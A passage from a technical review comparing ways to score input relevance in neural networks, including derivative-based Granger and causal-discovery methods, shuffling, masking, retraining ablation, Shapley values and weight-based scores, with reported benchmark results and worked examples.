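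DAGMA-DCE was more accurate in the Gaussian process test. Its graphs led to fewer errors about which variables to adjust for when estimating a causal effect, and they had fewer wrong links in systems of up to 30 variables. In the random network test it was only competitive. Waxman and colleagues argue that this second test favours column norms, because every simulated weight had an absolute value of at least 0.5, which made real links easy to tell from small ones. DAGMA-DCE was slower than DAGMA but much faster than NOTEARS-MLP, partly because Waxman and colleagues gave it a tenth of DAGMA's maximum number of training steps and started it from a briefly trained DAGMA model.

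Derivatives also make the cut-off for deleting links easier to justify. A cut-off of 0.25 on D_j removes a link if a small increase in the cause typically changes the effect by less than a quarter as much. An engineer or a doctor could judge whether that cut-off is reasonable and choose a different one for each link, but would find it hard to judge a cut-off of 0.3 on a column norm.

### Derivatives as Granger scores

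The first Jacobian method for time series, JGC, kept its penalty on the first layer. In *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022) train one network per target, as in the cMLP. Each input passes through its own gate, which multiplies it by a single weight, and the penalty applies to these gate weights. After training, JGC scores each input by the average absolute derivative of the network's output with respect to that input, rather than by its gate weight.

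Suryadi and colleagues compared JGC with the cMLP on several simulated systems. For the cMLP, they chose the best penalty and ranked links by the size of their non-zero weights. Tank and colleagues had ranked links by how long they survived as the penalty grew, so this is a more direct test of weight sizes. The results, as AUPRC, went both ways:

| System | cMLP | JGC |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
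| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 0.991 | 0.929 |
| Predators and prey | 0.404 | 0.995 |
| Simulated brain scans | 0.187 | 0.438 |

Column norms ranked the links almost perfectly in the more chaotic Lorenz system but poorly in the predator-prey system. Suryadi and colleagues think JGC did better on the brain scans because it also receives the other series' values at the time of the prediction, which the cMLP does not. The brain-scan result may therefore have little to do with derivatives.

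Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, moved the penalty to the derivatives as well. Their method, JRNGC, trains a single network to forecast every series and minimises

forecast error + λ × size of the input-output Jacobian.

The Jacobian has a separate entry for each input and target, unlike the first layer of a joint network, so the penalty can push the entry for temperature and the river towards zero while leaving the one for temperature and the neighbouring stream alone. Training also can't reduce this penalty by shrinking the first layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's, since that leaves the derivatives unchanged.

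There are two versions. JRNGC-L1 adds up the absolute derivatives, which is slow with many series. JRNGC-F adds up their squares and estimates the total from derivatives of random mixtures of the outputs, which needs far fewer backward passes. Zhou and colleagues report these AUPRC scores for graphs that ignore the lag of each link:

| Method | Linear system, 100 series | Lorenz-96, F = 10 | Lorenz-96, F = 40 | Simulated brain scans |
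|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 0.851 | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.726 |
| JGC | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.943 | 0.536 |
| JRNGC-L1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.707 |
| JRNGC-F | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.749 |

The clearest gain is on the linear system. On Lorenz-96 with F = 10, the cMLP's score was already close to the maximum. On the brain scans, the cMLP beat JRNGC-L1 and, unlike in the earlier comparison, JGC. The result against JGC probably changed because the two comparisons differed in scoring as well as in choice of recordings. Suryadi and colleagues left out links from a series to itself, which are usually easy to find. Zhou and colleagues report that 14.67% of possible links are true, which works out at 33 of 225 pairs, a total that includes every series paired with itself.

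All the methods were weak on DREAM-3, a set of simulated gene networks with 100 genes and 966 time points. Across the five networks, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.68 for JRNGC-F and from 0.51 to 0.64 for the cMLP. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results to overfitting caused by too little data.

### Is the gain due to the derivatives?

JRNGC differs from the cMLP in its architecture, its penalty and its readout (the formula that turns the trained network into scores), so a higher overall AUPRC doesn't show which of these helped. Zhou and colleagues tested the penalty separately by training their network without it and still scoring links by derivatives. The table compares the results with the cMLP. The linear scores are lower than before because a link now had to have the right lag to count as correct.

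| AUPRC | Linear system, 100 series | Simulated brain scans | Lorenz-96, F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 0.770 | 0.726 | 0.968 |
| Derivatives without the penalty | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.959 |
| Derivatives with the penalty | 0.950 | 0.749 | 0.989 |

Without the penalty, derivatives did worse than the cMLP's weights on the first two systems and about the same on the third. Derivatives accurately describe how the network responds to its inputs, including any responses it learned by fitting noise. On Lorenz-96, the penalty raised the error on the training data from 0.005 to 0.020 and lowered the error on new data from 0.109 to 0.083, which is consistent with reduced overfitting.

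Depth also mattered. The Lorenz-96 network in the table had five extra blocks of layers, and without them and the penalty, its AUPRC fell from 0.959 to 0.571. The clearest comparison for the penalty's effect is an ordinary LSTM with and without it, because the architecture and readout stayed the same. Adding the penalty raised the LSTM's AUPRC from 0.539 to 0.929 on Lorenz-96 with F = 40. The cLSTM, which penalizes first-layer weights, scored 0.854.

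These comparisons between JRNGC, JGC and the cMLP support penalising derivatives during training, but they don't show how much accuracy a cMLP user would gain just by computing derivatives at the end. A simple test that none of them includes would be to train a penalised network for one target, score its inputs by column norm and by derivative, and see which ranking is closer to the truth.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

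Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, simplify the approach to a joint network with one hidden layer and a penalty on absolute derivatives. They also add a significance test, because derivatives in a trained network are rarely exactly zero. They scramble the timing of each series while preserving its rhythms, retrain the network on many scrambled datasets, and keep a link only if its score is unusually high compared with those from the scrambled data.

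Their method, GCD, scored an AUPRC of 0.975 on a 40-variable Lorenz-96 system with F = 40, against 0.943 for the cMLP. On DREAM4, another set of simulated gene networks, about 2% of possible links are real, so guessing would score about 0.02. The cMLP did no better, scoring between 0.015 and 0.025. GCD scored between 0.07 and 0.14, which is several times better than guessing but still makes it a poor guide to any particular gene.

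The largest difference was on a medical benchmark, where the cMLP scored 0.463 and GCD scored 0.904. Liu and colleagues removed the significance test and found that it contributed only about 1% on this benchmark. They didn't test the readout separately from the penalty and the architecture. Data from real factories was harder. On data from a food-processing plant, GCD found 71% of the true links, compared with 21% for the cMLP, but 60% of the links GCD reported were false. GCD's graph needed 113 corrections to match the true graph, compared with 100 for the cMLP's, although Liu and colleagues write that GCD needed the fewest.

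Other recent work applies derivatives to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove when derivatives identify the true links in a time series. Let p be the probability density of the next value of series i, given the past. A past value x_j is a direct cause if and only if

average of (∂ log p / ∂x_j)² > 0.

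If the noise is Gaussian with a constant variance s², this average equals D_j²/s², where D_j is the root-mean-square derivative of the best forecast. If x_j affects only the variance of the next value, D_j is zero, but the more general formula still gives a positive value.

The theorem assumes that no hidden variable creates false links, that no effect happens within one time step, that the model receives enough lags, and that effects don't cancel exactly in the data. It applies to the true distribution, which a trained network only approximates. It also separates zero from non-zero derivatives without ranking the non-zero ones. In simulations, accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues added hidden variables. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) likewise derives its graph from the positions of the non-zero entries in a Jacobian.

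Wang and colleagues also compared attention weights in transformers with a gradient-based score that follows the signal through all the layers. Attention weights control how much each position in the input contributes to the next layer, and people often read them as importance scores. They gave fairly accurate graphs in one-layer transformers but revealed little about the links in deep ones, where the gradient-based score did well. This pattern is what we would expect if internal values are less informative about the output the more layers come after them, although attention weights aren't first-layer weights.

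The accuracy of a Jacobian readout also depends on the forecasting model. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery* scores links by the Jacobian of a transformer that groups series by location. On a Lorenz-96 system with 128 variables, it reached an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means that every link is right. When a fixed grouping that ignored location replaced the learned one, with the same Jacobian readout, the F1 score fell to 0.77 and the number of wrong links rose from about 10 to 202.

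*Transforming Causality* (2025) approximates the derivative by moving each input up and down by a small amount and recording the difference in the forecast. It then divides the scores for each target by the largest one, so the top input always scores 1 and gets an arrow, even if nothing in the data predicts that target.

### What derivatives miss

A derivative describes an arbitrarily small change, and the effect of a realistic change can be very different. Consider

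f(x₁, x₂) = 0.01·sin(1000x₁) + x₂.

The root-mean-square derivative is about 7 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. But changing x₁ by any amount moves the output by at most 0.02, while increasing x₂ by 1 increases the output by 1. A trained network's output rarely fluctuates this sharply, though an overfitted network can have small ripples that inflate its derivatives.

Flat regions cause the opposite error. Suppose a river gauge reads either below 9 or above 11, and the network computes

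f(x) = ReLU(x − 9.5) − ReLU(x − 10.5).

The output is 0 for every low reading and 1 for every high one, so the gauge completely determines the forecast. But the derivative is zero at every case in the data, and so is D_j. The path product is 2, which is at least consistent with an effect. Saturated sigmoid units also produce nearly flat regions, where the derivative is close to zero.

The derivative may have no useful meaning for a yes-or-no input. An alarm, for example, is either 0 or 1. The functions x and 3x² − 2x³ agree at both values, but the first has a slope of 1 there and the second has a slope of 0. The data don't determine which curve the network should follow between the two values, and Waxman and colleagues exclude discrete data for this reason. The quantity that matters is f(1) − f(0), which we can find by running the network with the input set to 0 and then to 1.

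Averaging over the data also leaves out how the network responds to inputs outside the data, such as those that would switch on a ReLU unit that no recorded reading does. Rare cases in the data can have almost no effect on the average, as happened with the floods in the previous section.

Correlated inputs leave gaps in the data that are harder to notice. Suppose two gauges always agree, so x₁ = x₂, and the network computes 101x₁ − 100x₂. On the data this equals x₁, so the forecast rises by 1 when both gauges rise by 1. The derivatives are 101 and −100 because each one measures how the forecast would change if one gauge moved and the other stayed fixed, and the data contain no such case.

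## How input interventions and retraining test relevance

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change to an input. To measure the effect of a larger change, we can alter the input and run the trained network again, which requires no access to its weights. We can also delete the input from the dataset and train a new network. People often call both procedures ablation, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an input is relevant.

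### Five tests

In this section, f(x_j, x₋ⱼ) is the trained network's output when input j has value x_j and the other inputs have values x₋ⱼ, and y is the true outcome. All averages are over the cases in a dataset, preferably one that was not used to train the network.

The simplest test sets input j to a chosen value α in every case and averages the output:

A_j(α) = average of f(α, x₋ⱼ)

Repeating this for many values of α gives a curve called a partial dependence plot. It shows only how the average output changes with α, and doesn't use the true outcomes. The curve can be flat even when the input affects the output, because effects in different cases can cancel. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is zero on average, A₁(α) is zero for every α.

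The other tests usually measure the change in error. Let E be the network's ordinary error, the average of (y − f(x))². Replacing input j by its mean x̄_j raises the error by

average of (y − f(x̄_j, x₋ⱼ))² − E.

Shuffling deals the values of input j out again at random, so that each case receives a value x_j′ from some randomly chosen case:

average of (y − f(x_j′, x₋ⱼ))² − E.

Shuffling an input's column keeps the same values but removes their connection with the outcome and the other inputs. Leo Breiman introduced this test in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

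Masking replaces an input's value with a placeholder, usually zero. In a forecasting model, the mask normally covers all the lags of a series at once. Standardised inputs have a mean of zero, so masking them with zero is the same test as replacing them with their mean.

All four of these interventions hold the network's weights and the other inputs fixed. Retrained ablation holds only the remaining data and the training procedure fixed. It deletes input j, trains a new network g on the other inputs and computes

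average of (y − g(x₋ⱼ))² − E.

This is much slower, since 777 inputs require 777 new networks, and part of each difference comes from the random starting weights.

A test that records a network's error can miss an input that affects its output. Suppose y = x₁, but the network has overfitted and computes x₁ + 0.5x₃, where x₃ is unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Its mean squared error is 0.25. Shuffling x₃ replaces one noise value with another, so the error stays at 0.25 and the score, which is the rise in error, is zero, even though the output changes in almost every case. Replacing x₃ with its mean removes the noise and gives a score of −0.25. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that for a perfect predictor, the rise in squared error from shuffling equals the average squared change in the output.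 For an imperfect network, a researcher who wants to know whether the function depends on an input should record the output.

### A duplicated input

Let y = 2x₁, where x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁. Suppose the network has learned to compute x₁ + x₂, which always equals y.

Replacing x₁ by its mean leaves an output of x₂, which falls short of the outcome by x₁, so the average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ gives x₁′ + x₂, which misses by x₁ − x₁′. The two values are independent, so the average squared error is the variance of their difference, 1 + 1 = 2. Shuffling produces twice the error of mean replacement because it adds a misleading signal as well as removing the true one. If we retrain without x₁, the new network can compute 2x₂, which has no error.

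| Rise in squared error | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace by the mean | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Shuffle | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Remove and retrain | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A different network that computes 2x₁ makes the same predictions on this dataset, but shuffling x₁ now raises the error by 8, and shuffling x₂ has no effect. A third network, 101x₁ − 99x₂, also fits the data perfectly, and shuffling x₁ raises its error by 20,402. The retraining scores are the same for all three networks because they don't depend on how the original network weighted the two copies. Input interventions therefore measure how much a given network relies on an input, while retrained ablation measures how much predictive information is lost when that input is removed from the data. Because x₂ is a copy of x₁, the first-layer weight on x₁ can be large even though its retraining score is zero.

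Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other. For linear regression, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that shuffling an input with coefficient β raises the mean squared error, on average, by 2β² times the input's variance. Retraining without the input raises the error by about β² times the part of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of the variance. When the input has coefficient 1 and variance 1, shuffling it raises the error by 2, while retraining without it raises the error by about 0.19.

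Discarding inputs because they have zeros in the table's last row is dangerous. Either copy can be removed on its own, but removing both raises the error to 4. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together and retraining. This is practical for ten inputs but not for 777, which form 301,476 pairs.

Retraining can also test a whole ranking at once. Varma (2020), in *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, ranked the 784 pixels of handwritten digits by shuffling, then trained new networks on only the top or the bottom tenth. Accuracy was 89.3% with the top tenth and 86.7% with the bottom tenth. Varma attributes the small gap to correlated pixels, which share their importance and so leave useful pixels in both groups. This can't fully explain the result, because a random tenth of the pixels averaged only 71.4%, well below the bottom tenth. A ranking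 by average derivative separated the groups as expected, with 88.0% accuracy for the top tenth and 15.3% for the bottom.

### Choosing the replacement value

Input interventions can detect the river gauge's effect, which derivatives missed. The gauge reads either below 9 or above 11, and changing its reading from 8 to 12 changes the network's output from 0 to 1.

The size of the measured effect still depends on the replacement value. Suppose 90% of readings are low. Replacing each reading with 0 changes the output in only 10% of cases, because 0 looks like another low reading. Replacing it with 12 would change the output in the other 90%. But if low and high readings were equally common and averaged 10, mean replacement would give the network a value that the gauge never shows, and the network would return 0.5. Reports of masking scores should therefore state the replacement value.

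Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, avoid depending on a single reference value. They treat the trained network as a structural causal model in which the inputs cause the output, and define the average causal effect of setting input j to α as

ACE_j(α) = A_j(α) − average of A_j over the input's whole range.

By default, the second term weights all values between the input's minimum and maximum equally. A user who knows which changes are realistic can give those changes more weight or pick a meaningful reference value. The effect is a curve in α, so it can show, for example, that a flower classifier favours one species at moderate petal widths and another at large ones.

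Chattopadhyay and colleagues contrast the average causal effect with integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline case to the case of interest. Take f = ab with the baseline a = 2, b = 2. Integrated gradients attributes about 3.5 to a in the case (3, 5) and about 51 in the case (3, 100), although a is 3 in both. They call this misleading, although raising a from 2 to 3 does add 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. Integrated gradients applies to a single case, while the average causal effect measures what setting a to 3 does across the data.

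Computing A_j(α) exactly means running the whole dataset through the network for every α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate it by

f(μ) + ½ × the sum over all pairs k, l of (∂²f/∂x_k∂x_l) × Cov(x_k, x_l),

where μ is the average case with input j set to α. The covariances come from the data, except that those involving input j are zero because the intervention fixes it. The formula assumes a smooth activation function. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction vanishes and the answer is just the output for one average case. Their own flower classifier used ReLU.

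Intervening on a network's inputs can be more informative than knowing how the data were generated, as a test with simulated sequences shows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built the sequences so that the first three values determined the class, then trained a small recurrent network to 98.94% accuracy. The third value had an average causal effect of zero, which looked like a mistake because that value helped determine the class. They then replaced each value in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. The prediction changed 1,956 times for the first value, 9 times for the second and never for the third. The network had learned to ignore the third value, which integrated gradients failed to detect. The evidence on the second value is thin because replacing it changed so few predictions.

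### Impossible cases

Shuffling one input while holding the others fixed can create cases that could never occur. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Training doesn't determine what the network does with such cases. For the network 101x₁ − 99x₂, whose two inputs are always identical in the data, the very large shuffling score comes entirely from cases in which they differ.

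Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome with ten inputs and known coefficients. The first five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and the first two were strongly correlated. Shuffling should rank these five equally because they have the same coefficient and spread. The ranking was correct in linear regression, but in random forests and in neural networks with 20 hidden units, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 networks on an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated inputs. The networks' predictions agreed where there were data but differed more the farther they were from the data, so part of the shuffling score reflected arbitrary differences between networks.

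Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input simulation and got a more favourable result for neural networks. Their network explained about 99% of the variance, and shuffling gave the correlated pair nearly the same scores as when the inputs were independent. Only the random forest inflated the pair's scores. Shuffling is therefore less of a problem when the network extrapolates well, but accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee that it will.

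In their most extreme example, Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars, with a linear regression that also included products of pairs of inputs. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84.3, so the model then did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. For a house worth 8.8, a standard explanation method that replaces inputs in a similar way used a prediction of about −1,000.

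To avoid such cases, they rescaled every input to follow a bell curve, predicted each input from the others, and shuffled only the prediction errors. This lowered the score for zoning from 220 to 0.72, while using knockoff copies of the inputs as replacements lowered it only to 54. Both methods are supposed to keep the replacements realistic, so a 75-fold difference between them is worrying. For a neural network on the same data, shuffling inflated the scores of the top two inputs but still ranked them first.

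### Breaking the link with other inputs or keeping it

These restricted methods are forms of conditional replacement, which draws the new value from those that input j takes when the other inputs have their current values. Ordinary shuffling is an interventional replacement because it breaks the link between input j and the other inputs. In the duplicated example, the only value of x₁ consistent with x₂ is the original one, so conditional replacement changes nothing and x₁ scores zero, even though the network relies on it for half its output.

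The "true" scores in the ten-input simulation depend on which kind of replacement one prefers. Borgonovo and colleagues measure the information that only a given input provides, so they put the correct score of each correlated input at 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9, compared with 0.167 when the inputs are independent. Someone who wants to know how the function responds would call 0.167 the correct score in both cases, because the coefficients are 1 in both.

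Most of the dispute is about using Shapley values, which come from game theory, to explain single predictions. The method starts from the average output and reveals a case's inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The method has to fill in values for the inputs that are still hidden, and it can draw them with or without taking into account the inputs already revealed.

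Janzing and colleagues argue that replacing an input should disregard its correlations with other inputs. In their example, a network returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above average. If x₂ comes first and we condition on it, we learn that x₁ must be 1, so x₂ gets the full ½, whereas it gets nothing if x₁ comes first. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, ¼, which is half of the total credit. With interventional replacement, x₂ gets zero in either order.

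Replacing a single input conditionally can therefore give zero importance to an input that the network uses, and conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that it ignores.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object that interventional replacement evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores for correlated inputs. The survey explains that interventional scores describe how the prediction would change if we forced an input to its baseline value, while conditional scores describe how the expected prediction changes when we learn the input's value. The two agree only if the inputs are independent.

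Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, in which the interventional version performed better. The tests used linear functions and defined an input's correct credit as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional Shapley values equal this quantity for any linear function, so the tests were almost certain to favor them. The tests don't address Aas and colleagues' objection, which is about nonlinear models in regions without data.

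Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what a network's function depends on. A computer program can be run on any combination of input values, and an input it ignores should get no credit. But the objection about impossible cases limits what we can infer from a large score, which might describe only the network's behaviour on combinations it will never receive.

### When one input causes another

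Both kinds of replacement treat the inputs symmetrically, which makes little sense if one input causes another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs to ordinary feed-forward networks don't cause each other, although they may share a hidden cause. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) drops this assumption and splits an input's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other inputs.

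Suppose a forecaster computes R + S, where R is rainfall and S is soil moisture. Rain wets the soil, so S = R + U, where U covers everything else that affects soil moisture. R and U are independent, each with variance 1. Shuffling one input's values measures only how much the forecaster relies on that input directly. The average squared change in output is 2 for rainfall and 4 for soil moisture, which has twice the variance. But if an extra unit of rain actually fell, the forecast would rise by 2, 1 directly and 1 through soil moisture.

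In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) measure what each input adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. They compare this to a relay race in which the second runner receives the baton late. The second runner's intrinsic contribution to the final delay excludes the time the first runner lost.

The method has three steps:

1. Write each input as a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. Here R has noise R, and S has noise U.
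2. Substitute these equations into the network, so that the output depends only on the noises. Here R + S = 2R + U, which has a variance of 5.
3. Measure how much of the output's variance each noise explains. Rainfall gets 4/5 and soil moisture 1/5.

In general, the share that a noise explains depends on which other noises we already know. If I is the set of known noises, the contribution of input j is

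[Var(E(output | I and noise j)) − Var(E(output | I))] / Var(output).

Saha and colleagues average each input's contribution either over all possible orders of the inputs or only over orders in which causes come before effects. If the inputs are independent, the contributions are simple combinations of Sobol' indices, an older way of dividing a model's output variance among its inputs.

This reverses the ranking from shuffling, and the reversal depends entirely on the causal graph. In the duplicated example, the copy has no noise of its own, so whichever of x₁ and x₂ causes the other gets 100% of the credit, even though the data and the network are the same in both cases. The user has to supply the graph, and the method assumes there are no hidden common causes.

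Saha and colleagues tested their rankings by setting the lower-ranked inputs to zero and measuring how much the output changed, with smaller changes counting as better. Their method did slightly better than shuffling on car fuel consumption (0.252 versus 0.276) and criminal records (about 0.52 versus 0.55), and the two scored equally on simulated data. Because the test is itself an input intervention, it measures direct reliance and cannot confirm that the intrinsic contributions are right.

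Three methods from 2026 also use a causal graph of the inputs. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that in cases like the rainfall example, interventional replacement leaves out rain's effect through the soil, while conditional replacement credits soil moisture for rain's contribution. They intervene on each arrow of the graph separately, so their method can assign separate credit to rain's direct arrow to the output and its arrow to the soil, and it credits soil moisture for its own contribution.

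Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend integrated gradients in *Causal Integrated Gradients* so that part of an input's credit passes back to its causes. In their work on genes, a model may use only a regulated gene, and ordinary methods then rank that gene above its regulator. Their method can credit the regulator even if the model ignores it. They accept this departure from the usual rule that ignored inputs get no credit because they want to find the drivers of a biological process. On simulated data with known causal effects, the method matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values with a fraction of the computation.

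Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a case in which a causal explanation and an input intervention disagree. A model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates the patient ate at breakfast. Both diabetes and breakfast raise glucose, but breakfast doesn't cause diabetes and is statistically unrelated to it. Conventional Shapley values show a large breakfast lowering the predicted risk, because it could explain a high glucose reading without diabetes. When Martin and Haufe intervene on the other inputs instead of conditioning on them, breakfast gets a score of zero.

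The model still needs the breakfast input. In this example, the best prediction for a patient with a glucose reading of 125 is a diabetes risk below 4% after an average breakfast and above 99% after no breakfast, so setting the breakfast input to zero would drastically change the prediction. The zero score is therefore a very poor description of what the model uses, even though it describes how breakfast relates to diabetes reasonably well.

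### Masking one series in a joint forecaster

Unlike first-layer weights, masking can show which inputs matter for each target in a joint network. If only the stream forecast uses today's air temperature, masking it raises the error of the stream forecast but does not change the river forecast.

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, use this to find Granger causes with one network. To test whether series i helps to forecast series j, they proceed as follows:

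1. Train a single network to forecast every series, with dropout in the hidden layers. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which discourages overfitting.
2. Keep the dropout on after training and choose one random pattern of switched-off units.
3. Forecast series j on test data with the complete inputs, then again with the whole past of series i set to zero, and compare the two errors.
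4. Repeat with many dropout patterns. The score for the link is the share of repetitions in which masking raised the error.

This score measures how consistently the error rises but not by how much, so a series that lowers the error by a trivial amount under every pattern still gets the maximum score of 1.

Sultan and Ombao tested the method on simulated systems of three series, A, B and C, with 1,000 time points. In a chain, A drives B and B drives C. In a fork, A drives B and C, and in a collider, A and B both drive C. The influence depends on the size of the driving value, not its sign, so a linear model could easily miss it.

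| Structure | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 0.89 ± 0.16 |
| Fork | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Collider | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Each row averages only three datasets, so one badly ranked dataset is enough to pull the chain's average down to 0.88. Excluding links from a series to itself, each system has only six possible links, two of them real, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they would be with 20 series. Sultan and Ombao report that the method also worked on Lorenz-96 with 20 variables, but they ran it only twice. The results suggest that a joint network can learn which series drive which, but there are too few to show how reliably masking recovers the links.

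A network trained only on complete data has had no examples of a series held at zero, so masking, like shuffling, can make it extrapolate. One possible remedy is input dropout, which masks randomly chosen series during training so that the network learns to predict without them. Sultan and Ombao compared training on complete inputs only, on masked inputs only, and on both. Their random masks always left at least one series unmasked.

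Input dropout also changes the network under test. In the duplicated-input example, a linear network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained in the ordinary way on y = 2x₁ could settle on weights of 1 each, and masking x₁ would then raise the error by 1. If training instead presents both inputs, only x₁ and only x₂ equally often, the best weights are 4/3 each. The output is then 8/3 times x₁ with both inputs present and 4/3 times x₁ with x₁ masked. The error is 4/9 in both cases, so masking x₁ no longer raises it. A more flexible network could avoid error in both cases by doubling the remaining input when the other is missing.

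Training with masks therefore makes the masking test behave more like retrained ablation, while requiring only one trained network instead of one per input. This is useful for finding Granger causes, because a Granger cause adds predictive information that the other series lack. But a forecaster retrained with input dropout is a different network from the one already in use and may rely on different inputs, so it may not explain the original's predictions.

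In Sultan and Ombao's simulations, a network with dropout only in its hidden layers and a penalty on large weights could already recover the links. One simulation was a linear system whose series all vary around zero, so masking a series with zeros replaced it with its average. River levels that never fall below two metres would be a harder test unless they were standardised first.

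## Measured agreement between learned weights and ablation

Adding up weights, shuffling inputs and retraining networks may rank the inputs in different orders. Researchers have compared these methods for more than twenty years, but some studies score learned gates, hidden units or single connections inside the network rather than the weights that leave an input. Good agreement for one kind of weight doesn't imply good agreement for another.

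### Input weights in ecology

Ecologists made the early comparisons, using the weights of inputs. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek applied seven methods to networks that predicted trout nest density from habitat features (*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*). Their weight score was a simplified version of Garson's algorithm. If they used the common simplification, in which the output weights cancel, the score depended only on the first layer.

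Both this score and a test that perturbed the inputs gave a good ranking, but neither was stable. Gevrey and colleagues preferred partial derivatives and rated the classical stepwise method lowest. The stepwise method adds or removes inputs and records the change in error. Two other tests, deleting an input's weights from the trained network and setting the input to its mean, gave identical results. We would expect this if the inputs were standardised to a mean of zero. Nobody knows how much each habitat feature matters to trout, so this comparison can't show which ranking was right.

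Olden, Joy and Death made the same criticism in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, and used simulated data with known importance instead. Olden's connection-weight score averaged 0.92 in similarity to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm scored lowest. According to a later review, the others were the seven methods from the trout study, so in this test a weight score was closer to the true ranking than both perturbation and stepwise removal.

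In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) got the opposite result, finding Garson's method preferable to Olden's in every sample. He argued that most such comparisons share methodological faults, and he ran a new simulation designed to avoid them.

The choice of simulated data could decide this contest. Suppose a network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which is the absolute value of x. Olden's score is 1 − 1 = 0, although the output depends on x. Garson's algorithm ignores signs and gives x credit. But in the earlier network whose two identical units cancelled, Olden's score of zero for the gauge was correct and Garson's credit was a mistake. Simulations with many V-shaped relationships would therefore favour Garson, and simulations in which networks learn cancelling weights would favour Olden.

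In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) tested an input intervention on simulated data with linear, nonlinear and correlated relationships. They randomised each input to trained networks in turn and recovered the true order of importance on every dataset. Olden's score did as well on some datasets and worse on others.

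Papadokonstantakis, Lygeros and Jacobsson (2006), in *Comparison of recent methods for inference of variable influence in neural networks*, compared a weight score with a test that omits inputs one at a time. Both gave results similar to those of a third method based on information theory, but they generally differed from automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method. Automatic relevance determination fits a separate penalty to each input's first-layer weights and treats an input as irrelevant if its penalty becomes very strong. Two weight-based methods can therefore disagree even when the networks are about equally accurate.

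### Fifty networks scored both ways

The most direct test applies a weight score and an input intervention to the same trained networks. *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (de Oña and Garrido, 2014) did this with 858 responses to a survey of bus passengers in Granada, Spain. Passengers rated twelve aspects of the service, such as frequency and cleanliness, and the networks used these ratings to predict how passengers rated its overall quality.

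De Oña and Garrido trained 1,500 networks with 1 to 30 hidden units. Networks with six hidden units predicted best, so they kept the 50 networks of that size, which differed only in their random starting weights. They scored each network's inputs with Olden's method and also by changing one input at a time by 10% to 50% of its value and recording the change in error.

The scores varied widely between networks. Under Olden's method, almost any of the twelve inputs could rank as the most or least important, depending on the starting weights. Perturbation scores were steadier for a few inputs. Frequency always scored at least 55% of the maximum, and cleanliness always scored less than 20%.

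Averaging each input's scores over the 50 networks removed most of this variation. The table shows half of the inputs, with the top score set to 100:

| Aspect of the service | Olden's score | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 76 | 64 |
| Information | 67 | 43 |
| Proximity | 55 | 23 |
| Cleanliness | 27 | 7 |
| Accessibility | 15 | 8 |

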